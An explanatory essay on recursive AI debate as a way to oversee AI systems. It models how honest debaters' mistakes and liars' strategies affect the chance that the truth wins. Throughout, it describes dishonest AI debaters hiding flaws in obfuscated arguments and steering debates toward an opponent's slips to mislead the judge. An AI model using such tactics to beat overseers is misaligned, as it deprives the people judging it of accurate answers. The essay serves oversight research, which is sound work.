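# Can an honest debater afford mistakes in recursive AI debate?

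## How recursive debate works and where an honest mistake can enter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. In recursive debate, the debaters break the disputed claim into smaller claims, choose one they disagree on, and break that one up in turn, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide directly.

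Debate is meant to help people judge work they could not evaluate on their own. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it did one, so human ratings are enough to train it. Ratings are not enough for work such as a proof thousands of pages long in a field the rater has never studied, but the rater may well be able to check a single inference in it. If two opponents who both understand the proof can narrow their disagreement to one inference, the rater only has to check that one. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but can check that the players follow the rules and count the score at the end. Whether a move is good depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, and a game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree even though it follows only one path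 through it.

All of this depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues present as empirical, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

### A debate about prime numbers

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the recursive game with the toy question of how many primes there are up to 20. The answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but a liar claims nine. Suppose the judge cannot count that far unaided.

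The liar has to support the nine with smaller claims, and says that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. Four is right for the upper range, so the honest debater objects to the five, correctly saying that there are only four primes up to 10. The next round covers only that objection. The liar now says that there are two primes from 6 to 10, which leaves three up to 5. Three is right (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime from 6 to 10. The splitting stops here, and the judge looks at the numbers 6 to 10 to decide who is right. Only 7 is prime, so the liar loses the whole debate on that one point.

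The liar's only possible defense was to read "between 5 and 10" as including 5, which would put two primes in the range. But then the two ranges would overlap and 5 would be counted twice, so the subclaims would no longer add up to the claim above them. Before objecting, the honest debater asked which reading the liar meant, and the liar had to commit to numbers greater than 5.

The *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims and defends them, and the *challenger* disputes them. (Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, each debater both builds arguments and objects to the other's.) In the primes debate the liar was the prover, but an honest prover could instead have defended the answer eight against a lying challenger. The number of subclaims at each split is the *width* q, and the number of rounds of splitting is the *depth* d. Both are two here. A complete check of the argument would visit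 all q^d endpoints, or leaves, which is four in this case, but the judge visited only one. The reduction in work is trivial here, but counting the primes up to about a million takes only twenty halvings, after which the judge does some addition and tests one number, while the full tree has over a million leaves.

The game relies on two facts about addition. If the total is false and the parts add up to it, at least one part is false, so an honest challenger always has something to attack. If the total is true and an honest prover has counted every part correctly, a liar has no false part to attack. Only the second fact depends on the prover counting correctly.

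### What the 2018 result establishes

Irving and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems need. They replaced the human with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question. Working alone, such a judge can solve the class of problems called P. If one AI system can give it evidence to check, such as a filled-in sudoku, it can solve the larger class NP. If two systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making statements, the judge's verdict answers a nested question: is there an opening statement for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on, such that the judge finally says yes? With a polynomial number of turns, questions of this form cover PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a manageable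 amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe this class is vastly larger than NP. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

A judge who can check only small things can settle questions far too large to check directly if both debaters play optimally, which is a lot to assume. The model assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though weak, never errs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), point out that the original framework requires an honest debater that can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), add that a winning strategy can exist even when no learner can find it.

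Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system can achieve optimal play, so what matters is approximately optimal play. They hoped that near the optimum both agents would still be trying to be honest, "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", but they described that hope as far from a solid argument.

### Completeness and soundness

Later work states the guarantees of a debate protocol as two properties, *completeness* and *soundness*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines them for a prover, Alice, and a challenger, Bob. Completeness requires that if the original claim is correct, Alice can win by "honestly and correctly" decomposing every claim, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if the original claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever Alice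 does.

The word "correctly" matters as much as "honestly" in that first definition, as the proof of completeness shows. In each round, Alice lists subproblems and writes down an answer to each. The proof assumes she can generate the right subproblems at every node of the tree and solve all of them. Her answers then fit together at each level, and her answer is correct whichever subproblem the debate moves to. By induction, this holds down to the leaf, where the human judgment agrees with her, so she wins with probability 1. The theorem does not cover an Alice who is just as honest but gets only 99 answers in 100 right.

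Soundness also requires the challenger, Bob, to be accurate. In the 2018 game, he has to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. Li and colleagues' protocol requires less of him. He picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. But the protocol's guarantee assumes that he gets those probabilities right.

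The soundness proof defines Alice's bad subclaims as those where her answer differs from the correct one, regardless of what she believes or intends. A procedure that finds lies among the subclaims therefore finds sincere errors just as well, and it cannot distinguish the two.

Newer protocols, built for debaters with limited computing power, only partly relax the requirement. In *prover-estimator debate*, the challenger estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The protocol guarantees that the prover gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error parameter, so some final answers can be wrong. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the guarantee requires debaters to make only claims they know the answer to, and to use arguments that do not depend on a small set of evidence.

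### Four kinds of honest mistake

From here on, an honest debater is one that says only what it believes, whether or not it is arguing for the correct answer. Many experiments assign one debater the correct answer and call it the honest one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that lying means asserting something one believes to be false, and that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. An honest debater can also be wrong about some of what it says, and there are several ways such a mistake can make it lose a debate it deserved to win.

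An honest prover can make a mistake by supporting a true conclusion with a false subclaim. Suppose the prover claims that 91 is not prime because 3 divides it. The conclusion is true, since 91 is 7 times 13, but the reason is false. A challenger who attacks the reason will win, and the judge will reach the wrong conclusion about 91. The prover could have avoided this by arguing that 7 divides 91.

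**A wrong answer to a subclaim.** An honest prover can ask the right subquestions but answer one incorrectly. In the primes debate, an honest prover defending eight might forget that 2 is prime and report three primes up to 10 and four above. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, a prover whose answers do not add up to the claim loses immediately, before any challenge, so this prover loses because its answers total seven. If the prover instead reports three and five, the total is correct, but a challenger can still pick either wrong answer. The *error rate* e is the chance that an honest prover's answer to a given subclaim is wrong.

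An honest challenger can make a mistake by disputing the wrong branch. When the liar claims there are nine primes, the challenger knows the total is false but misjudges where the error is, and disputes the upper range, where the liar's count of four is correct. The liar is then defending a true claim, and the remaining rounds can't return to the false half, so even a perfectly accurate judge will rule for the liar. Barnes and colleagues describe cases where the honest side can do no better than guess which half to dispute. A liar can try to create such cases with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate.

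**A judge may reject a true point because it is badly worded.** Barnes and colleagues gave human debaters questions from a book of physics puzzles and allowed them 250 characters for an argument. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable readings, depending on whether the iceberg includes the air and whether displacement means the volume below the waterline or the effect of the weight. Liars used this ambiguity to slide from one meaning to another, but the judge could not just penalise vagueness, because honest debaters inevitably said ambiguous things too. The problem was worse because the judge was told that exactly one player was trying to make true claims, and that a player should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. An honest debater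 who words something carelessly can then look just like a liar caught changing the story.

Real mistakes do not always fit just one of these kinds. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano publish part of an honest argument about icebergs with more than twenty nodes, and remark that the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined node 9. The person who built the argument had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it, and would have needed to restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg. Nothing suggests that the conclusion was false, but the debater could not defend the argument for it before a judge, so the mistake falls somewhere between the first kind and the fourth.

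### The judge's errors are a separate problem

A judge can also err when the honest debater has made no mistake. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate*, lists this as a limitation, because people may be too biased, or not clever enough, to judge well even after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to its simplest fact. The first experiment with debate illustrates this. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit chosen in advance. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, while the same classifier was 59.4% accurate when shown random pixels. Neither side could lie about a pixel, and both chose their moves by searching through thousands of continuations with full access to the judge. The search was not exhaustive, so some of the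 honest side's losses may reflect weak choices of pixel, but that side never asserted anything false. Irving and colleagues found that the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, which suggests blind spots in the classifier, or in a game that let players reveal only nonzero pixels.

Judge error also behaves differently in theory. Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters discover the truth from a series of verdicts. They construct problems that a learner can master with a fixed number of mistakes, c, as long as every verdict is right. If k verdicts are corrupted, every learner makes at least on the order of c times k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the number of extra mistakes per bad label shrinks towards one. This is a problem for debate that better debaters would not remove, though they would cure the four kinds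 of mistake above. Some cases of the fourth kind could be either the debater's mistake or the judge's. A workable test is to count the mistake as the debater's if a clearer statement of the same point would have won.

### The question in exact form

Hold the judge fixed, then, and assume the judge rules correctly on any leaf that a debater states clearly. Let T(e, d) be the chance that a debater defending a true claim wins a debate of depth d when honest debaters err at rate e, and let F(e, d) be the chance that a debater defending a false claim wins under the same conditions. The *honest advantage* is the difference:

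A(e, d) = T(e, d) − F(e, d)

(Where the judge gives scores instead of wins, average reward replaces probability.) At e = 0, completeness makes T equal to 1 and soundness keeps F close to 0, so the advantage A is nearly 1 at any depth the protocol covers. When e is above zero, an honest prover can lose true claims, which lowers T. Honest challengers who misjudge where a fault lies let false claims through, which raises F, while dishonest debaters also make mistakes, which lowers F. Because e counts only provers' answers, a full account needs a second rate for misplaced challenges. How does A change as e and d grow, and is it still above zero at the depths where people would need the method?

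## The case that one honest mistake is enough to lose

The pessimistic answer is that A falls quickly as debates get deeper, because a single point can decide a recursive debate. An honest prover who is right about the conclusion and almost every step leading to it can still lose if the debate ends on a step it got wrong.

### The last contested point decides the whole debate

Under Barnes and colleagues' 2020 rules, each debater supports its position with two to four claims per round, and its opponent may object to any of them. The debater who made the claim can concede the objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the game. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand what the words mean, but rules only on the last one. If an honest debater has made eleven sound claims and one false one, and the debate goes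 into the false one, the sound claims don't affect the result.

These rules favor a dishonest debater who looks for the false claim. Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose which objection to pursue, so they assumed the worst and let the dishonest debater choose. They also noticed that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a more than 10% chance of success. A dishonest debater who is losing therefore has reason to try long shots. Each player could raise as many objections as would fit into 250 characters.

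Irving and colleagues made the original game just as severe. Because a debate follows only one branch of the argument, refuting one of the opponent's points has to be enough to win, whereas in competitive debating between humans, a team is penalized for leaving an argument unanswered. A debater can't escape by changing its answer, either. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater in the two-player game is stuck with its own misstatements, but Irving and colleagues also considered a variant in which a different agent makes each statement, so that no agent has a motive to defend an earlier agent's "unintentional misstatement".

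Newer protocols keep the rule. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the prover wins if its answer at the last level matches the human judgment, and otherwise loses. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover says that 66 support the claim but has misread one of them, so only 65 do. The claim is still true, since 50 is a majority, but the prover loses if the challenger happens to draw the misread paper and the judge looks at it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol with a reward in every round, but the rewards grow by a constant factor each round, so a mistake in the last round loses the most reward.

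### A debater caught in a falsehood should lose

Barnes and colleagues' rule that a debater caught lying should lose depends on judges assuming that at least one side always tells the truth, so whoever is caught lying must be the other one. This assumption makes judging much easier, because spotting a lie may take only one clear contradiction, while weighing the overall strength of two arguments is hard. The judge can also accept anything both sides agree on.

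Once honest debaters make mistakes, though, a false statement no longer shows which debater is dishonest. It may also reveal little about the original question. Irving and colleagues already suggested that judges punish a misleading statement even when the debate's outcome leaves that question unanswered.

Barnes and colleagues knew that real debaters would not always fit the assumption. They argued that honesty is the optimal strategy as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, regardless of what the judge does when both sides say false things. But this claim is about optimal play, and a debater with an error rate above zero is not playing optimally. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a system might never learn a winning honest strategy in training if the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty and not gradual improvement towards it.

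The cross-examination rule makes things harder for a fallible debater. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, ask the same question about ten times, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This is meant to expose liars who change their story, but it works equally well on an honest debater who is occasionally confused. If each of ten answers independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. An honest debater can even lose without making a mistake. In the small experiment *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges sometimes ruled against the honest side after a spot check wrongly marked a true statement as false.

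Admitting some doubt does not protect an honest debater if the judge simply picks the better answer. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest debater who correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, against a liar who says 99.99%. The judge prefers the liar's answer whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98 times in 100. To fix this, they replaced the win-or-lose verdict with a scoring rule.

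### How much the liar has to know

Against a perfect opponent, one mistake is always enough to lose. The definition of a debate protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), like completeness, does not allow for an honest prover that errs. In a game with two possible verdicts and no hidden information, one side can force a win from any position. If the honest side makes a move that gives up a winning position, the liar can then force a win, but whether it does depends on whether it can find the right reply.

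In a simple model, an honest prover defends a true claim for d rounds. In each round it gives q answers, each independently wrong with probability e, and the liar picks one to dispute. The prover loses if that answer is wrong; otherwise, the answer becomes the claim for the next round.

A *blind* liar cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so it picks at random. The prover needs only the d answers that the liar happens to pick to be right, which has probability

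(1 − e)^d

A *watchful* liar spots any error among the q answers the prover has just given. The prover now has to get all q answers right in every round, so its chance of surviving is

(1 − e)^(qd)

A *foresighted* liar can predict every answer the prover would give anywhere in the tree, and can steer towards an error many rounds away. The prover survives only if the whole tree contains no mistake:

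(1 − e)^N, where N = q + q² + … + q^d

For a prover that is wrong 1% of the time and gives two answers per round, the chances of winning are as follows.

| Rounds | Blind liar | Watchful liar | Foresighted liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 54% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | about one in a billion |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | effectively zero |

At ten rounds, the tree holds 2,046 answers. A prover that is right 99% of the time will get about twenty wrong, and the foresighted liar needs only one. It is an open question how well a real liar could foresee these mistakes, since a copy of the prover might predict its answers well but share its blind spots.

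A dishonest debater that can't tell which answers are wrong can still find a mistake if the debate is repeated often enough. Li and colleagues' challenger also picks at random, and a single debate may easily miss a false answer. Their protocol therefore repeats the debate many times, so that a prover with a false claim almost certainly loses at least one run. The repetition also makes a prover with a true claim and a few wrong answers more likely to lose. If it gives the same answers every time, random picks will eventually reach every branch, and its chance of surviving all the runs falls from (1 − e)^d towards (1 − e)^N, where e is the chance that an answer is wrong, d is the number of rounds and N is the number of answers across all branches. If it makes fresh mistakes in each run, with 1% of answers wrong, ten runs of a ten-round debate cut its chance of making no mistakes from 90% to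 about 37%.

### How accurate the honest prover has to be

Suppose the designers of a protocol can accept an honest prover losing at most a share δ of the debates in which it defends a true claim. Against a blind liar, they need

(1 − e)^d ≥ 1 − δ

When de is small, (1 − e)^d is close to 1 − de, so the condition becomes

e ≤ δ/d, approximately

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, which makes δ 10%. In a ten-round debate, the prover could then be wrong about 1% of the time, but only if nothing else went wrong, since its own mistakes would use up nearly all of the 10%. In a twenty-round debate, which is enough to count the primes up to a million by repeated halving, the limit falls to 0.5%.

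The more a liar can see, the lower the error rate an honest debater can tolerate. Against a watchful liar, the limit is about δ/(qd), or 0.5% for ten rounds with two answers each. Against a foresighted liar, it is about δ/N, or one wrong answer in 20,000 for the same debate. With this liar, each extra round divides the tolerable error rate by roughly q, so adding a few rounds can cancel a large improvement in accuracy.

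Honest challengers make mistakes too. Let m be the chance that an honest challenger disputes the wrong branch when exactly one branch is false. It has to choose correctly d times in a row, so it catches the liar with probability (1 − m)^d, and the liar gets away with a false claim the rest of the time. If the honest prover faces a blind liar, the honest advantage is

A = (1 − e)^d + (1 − m)^d − 1

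With both error rates at 1% and ten rounds, A is about 0.81, which is not very alarming. But a liar can raise m far above 1%.

### Honest arguments can be long and fragile too

Barnes and Christiano show how a liar can hide an error in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion, the liar picks a side claim that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both the side claim and that it implies the conclusion. Exactly one of these statements is false. If the side claim is false, the first statement is false, and if it is true, the second is false because a true claim cannot imply a false conclusion. Neither debater knows which statement is false. The liar can defend each statement with the same trick, and after ten splits the argument has 1,024 final statements, one of which is false.

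An honest challenger can only guess at each split, so m is one half, and it finds the false leaf once in 1,024 debates. The liar wins the other 99.9%. An honest prover with a 1% error rate wins only 90% of its debates against a blind liar, so A is now about −0.09, and defending a falsehood wins more often than defending a truth. With a flawless prover, A would still be positive, but only about 0.001. At this depth, an error rate of one in 10,000 is enough to cancel that.

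The judge cannot easily tell the two arguments apart. In Barnes and Christiano's comparison, every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Honest mistakes remove this difference. At a 1% error rate, an honest argument with 1,024 leaves contains about ten false ones, so a judge checking leaves at random would find an error in it about ten times as often as in a liar's argument of the same size with one false leaf.

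Perhaps honest arguments are usually short, in which case length alone might give the liar away. Barnes and Christiano considered this and found that it doesn't hold. Honest arguments can also be long and fairly conjunctive, meaning that many steps all have to be right for the conclusion to follow, so one bad node may sink the whole argument. (The honest arguments they mapped out for physics puzzles had around thirty nodes each before they were half drawn.)

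Arguments get long because the expert has to explain things to an outsider. An expert may reach an answer quickly through intuition and shortcuts that have worked before. In a debate, the expert has to justify those shortcuts to the judge or argue without them, and the result may look nothing like the original reasoning. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with an equally reliable argument that a layperson can check step by step. If an argument has a hundred steps that all have to hold, 90% confidence in the whole requires an error rate of about one in a thousand per step. The expert is also more likely to make mistakes on steps added for the judge than on familiar ones, so a longer argument may raise e as well as d.

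### Where opponents attack the model

The model uses one error rate for every round and treats errors as independent. Neither assumption is quite right, and correcting them would probably help the honest side. Smaller claims are usually easier to get right, so e should fall towards the leaves, where most of the answers are. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since one wrong belief can produce several wrong answers. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more debates free of mistakes.

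A bigger dispute is over the assumption that a debater always loses once the debate reaches one of its wrong answers. For example, the prover who forgets that 2 is prime reports three primes up to 10. If a liar disputes that count, the prover, still forgetting the 2, reports two primes up to 5 and one from 6 to 10. The second count is correct, so the prover wins if the liar disputes it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a prover who remembers the 2 at this stage does worse. Its counts, three and one, are both correct but don't add up to the three it already claimed, so it loses at once. Critics of the pessimistic view would change the rules to let a debater take back an answer. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a running score, in which a debater loses points for each defeated argument but can still do well afterwards.

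Other critics deny that a sound argument should depend on every one of its steps. In the example of the 99 papers, the prover would have to misread 17 of the 66 supporting papers before the majority flipped, and with a 1% error rate it would misread fewer than one on average. Li and colleagues' protocol makes a prover lose if its argument is too sensitive to such errors, but it does not yet protect a prover that misreads a single paper.

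The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on a liar who can find mistakes the prover missed and who makes none of its own. People who expect honest debaters to keep their advantage doubt both assumptions. They also question whether the honest side needs to win every debate, because training responds to average reward, and a debater who wins 90% of the time by telling the truth has no reason to start lying unless lying wins more often.

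## The case that the game still favours the truth

A real liar will sometimes misjudge which subclaims are true, attack sound points and overlook weak ones. If both sides play imperfectly, the honest debater can make mistakes, as long as it wins more often when defending a truth than a debater would when defending a falsehood.

### Why the liar has the harder position

As in the primes debate, a false claim has a false part at every level, down to a false leaf. A liar can choose where to put the flaw and try to hide it, but can't remove it. An argument for a true claim may have no flaw. Any flaw it does have is accidental, and the opponent can't count on finding it.

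Irving and colleagues add that the two debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Training by self-play keeps their strength about equal, because the same network plays both sides.

There may also be more arguments for the truth than against it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite biases each submit four historical examples, which the politician checks. One economist has 32 examples and the other has eight, so both can find four. But the politician can announce in advance a random ranking of all possible sets of four, and favor whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist can choose from 35,960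 sets and the other from only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time.

Under that rule, an honest economist can overlook many examples with little harm. If they forget half of the 32, they still have 1,820 sets to choose from, and the wrong side's chance rises only to about 4%. False statements are much more dangerous, because an economist who submits even one example that doesn't support their side loses immediately. Heckett and Conitzer's guarantees also depend on the right side having many more arguments, which may not be true of a long proof with only one route to its conclusion.

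Experiments give some support to the idea that truth has an edge in debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, even when they held strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, though their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons. Neither study shows how often a debater makes a mistake in a given round, which is what matters over a long recursive debate.

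### A model in which both sides err

A simple model shows how the edge changes with depth. At each level of the debate, if the disputed claim is true, then with probability a the debate moves to an answer the prover got wrong, and the prover is now defending a falsehood. If the claim is false, then with probability b the challenger picks a branch that happens to be true, and the prover is now defending a truth. After d rounds, the judge rules correctly on the last claim.

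Let W_T(d) be the prover's chance of winning when the current claim is true and d rounds remain, and W_F(d) its chance when the claim is false. Each depends only on what happens in the next round:

W_T(d) = (1 − a) W_T(d − 1) + a W_F(d − 1)

W_F(d) = b W_T(d − 1) + (1 − b) W_F(d − 1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

W_T(d) − W_F(d) = (1 − a − b) [W_T(d − 1) − W_F(d − 1)]

So each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. With no rounds left, the prover wins with certainty if the claim is true and loses with certainty if it is false, so the gap starts at 1. After d rounds it is

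W_T(d) − W_F(d) = (1 − a − b)^d

This is the honest advantage A. It is the same for the challenger, whose chances are one minus the prover's.

The gap stays positive at any depth as long as a + b is less than 1. This is a weak condition, requiring only that a true claim be more likely than a false one to lead to a true claim in the next round. It can hold even when both sides make mistakes and the honest side plays poorly.

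With a and b both at 1% and ten rounds, the gap is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. The prover wins 91% of the time when the original claim is true and 9% when it is false. An honest prover can lose the debate by making a mistake, but mistakes are rare enough that the verdict is usually right.

The debate's starting state does matter less with each round. The model is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. According to *4 Markov chains*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, the influence of the starting state fades geometrically, at a rate given by the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. Here that eigenvalue is 1 − a − b, so with both error rates at 1%, the influence takes about 34 rounds to halve.

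### Losing the liar's flaw costs more than rare slips

The two error rates enter the formula in the same way, so an extra percentage point of either is equally harmful. But the rates are unlikely to be equal. An honest prover that knows its subject might make a mistake 1% of the time, whereas an honest challenger facing an obfuscated argument can only guess which of two branches contains the flaw, so its error rate, b, is 50%.

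The table gives the gap between the prover's chances with a true claim and with a false one, when a is 1%.

| Chance b of picking a true branch | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.0008 | less than one in a million |

At b = 50% and ten rounds, the gap is 0.0008. The prover wins about 98% of the time whether its claim is true or false, because the challenger has almost no chance of following a falsehood through all ten rounds. Making the prover perfect would raise the gap only to 0.001, while halving b would raise it to 0.05, about sixty times its current size. So someone trying to improve a debate like this should help the challenger locate flaws before trying to eliminate the prover's last few errors.

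Even a simple lie can give a high b. In Li and colleagues' example of the published papers, suppose the prover says that two thirds support the claim when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the papers are then misreported, so a challenger who draws one at random from the supposed two thirds has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one, and b can be as high as 75%. Catching a lie a quarter of the time is good for a spot check. But if every level of a ten-round debate has b at 75% and a at 1%, the gap is below one in a million, which is why their protocol relies on repetition.

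### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a and b are the same in every round and don't depend on what happened earlier, so it can't represent a foresighted liar, who steers towards an error several levels below. It can represent a watchful liar, but with a higher value of a. If an honest prover gives two answers per round, each with a 1% chance of error, a liar who spots any error raises a to about 2%. With b still at 1%, the ten-round gap then falls from 0.82 to 0.74.

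The honest prover's high win rate depends mostly on the assumption that a prover who has slipped plays on as a liar would. Once the debate reaches a false claim, the model gives the challenger the same chance b of losing track of the flaw, whether the prover introduced it deliberately or by mistake. The honest prover gets through ten rounds without a slip only 90% of the time, but when b is 50% it wins 98% of its debates, because the challenger usually loses track of the flaw.

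An honest debater might not benefit from obfuscation. If it doesn't notice its error, it will keep defending the claim sincerely, but it won't build an obfuscated argument around a flaw it doesn't know about. If it does notice, it can't keep asserting a claim it no longer believes. Suppose challengers lose track of a liar's hidden flaw half the time but of an honest prover's accidental one only 1% of the time. Over ten rounds, the honest prover wins 91% of its debates and the liar wins 98%, so lying is the better strategy.

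A harsher version of the model, in which a slip always loses and a liar who reaches a true branch is safe, gives the survival formulas of the pessimistic case. In that version, with a at 1% and ten rounds, the honest advantage turns negative once b passes about 21%. The truth is therefore guaranteed an edge only if the model treats accidental and deliberate flaws alike. That choice hardly matters with b at 1%, because few slips escape the challenger in any version, but with b at 50% it determines which side has the edge.

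Accidental flaws could also be harder to find than deliberate ones. An honest challenger facing a false claim knows there is a flaw somewhere, while a liar challenging a true claim doesn't know whether the prover has made a mistake. If that is the larger effect, the model underestimates the honest side's chances.

### What a game of Go says about the players' mistakes

A game of Go can be informative even though both players make mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a research system trained by debate is safe. It borrows a comparison from Irving and colleagues, in which one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. An ideal debate would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every path, which is impractical. But good debaters anticipate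 how the debate would go after each possible move and choose accordingly, so the result of a single path is evidence of who would have won the full exploration.

The argument by Buhl and colleagues allows for mistakes by the honest debater. They expect training to reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much on average by changing its overall policy. A debater at that equilibrium can still lose individual debates it should have won. Buhl and colleagues accept a system that gives wrong answers in a small fraction of cases, and restrict it to work where a few errors can't do great harm. They expect the judge's random errors to cancel out over training, and worry only about systematic ones.

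How much one game reveals depends on how forgiving the game is and how well the players can tell good moves from bad. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies artificial games much like the two-state model. Every position is a win for one player or the other. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. If γ is 1, only one move keeps the win.

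Suppose both players choose among q moves at random. It follows from Nguyen and Ramanujan's formulas that each move multiplies the difference between starting in a won position and starting in a lost one by

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/q)

So k has the same role as 1 − a − b. With two moves to choose from and γ = 1, k is 0.5, and the difference after ten random moves is about 0.001, the same as in a debate between a perfect prover and a guessing challenger. With γ = 0.1, k is 0.95, and the difference after ten moves is still about 0.6.

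Chess is often unforgiving by this measure. Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to evaluate positions and found a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50% of those they sampled. A game between experts is still informative, because experts rarely choose the losing moves. An honest challenger facing an obfuscated argument is more like someone moving at random. It may be very capable in general, but it can't tell which branch to pick, so the outcome of the debate is weak evidence about the original claim.

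Relying on a player's general strength has another problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. These opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defenses, including further training against such attacks and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

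In debate, a low slip rate against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't guarantee one against an opponent trained to cause slips. In the model, a could jump from 1% to something far higher without any change in the honest prover. The extra errors wouldn't average out like random ones, because the opponent would provoke the same mistake repeatedly.

### When the truth has enough time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) examines how the number of points each side can make affects whether debate favours the truth. In its *feature debates*, the world is a long list of features, some of which determine the answer to the question being debated. Two debaters give their answers and then take turns revealing features, N each. The judge updates correctly on what they reveal and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief. Debaters don't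 lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it, but they can still mislead by choosing which features to reveal.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the right answer, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the result is as wrong as possible in the worst case, and for some questions the average error is one half on a scale from zero to one.

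In Kovařík and Carey's model, an honest debater can waste as many turns as it has beyond the number of features that matter. If ten features matter and each side has twelve turns, the honest debater can spend two on irrelevant points and still prove its case. With ten turns, it can't waste any. The model doesn't cover the mistake of making a false point.

"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" describes three kinds of question on which the truth does badly. A question can be unfair because one answer needs more argument than the other. To prove that ten conditions all hold, the honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any of them. A debate can also be unstable. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are present, a single hidden feature can reverse it, and the judge learns nothing until the last one is revealed. If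 the judge expects most features to be absent, they confidently change their mind each time a new one is revealed, so the last speaker wins.

Finally, a liar can stall by revealing something that looks fatal to the honest case but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater then has to use a turn to give that explanation, and some distractions take several turns to explain away. An honest debater that would have had two turns to spare for its own mistakes can lose both this way.

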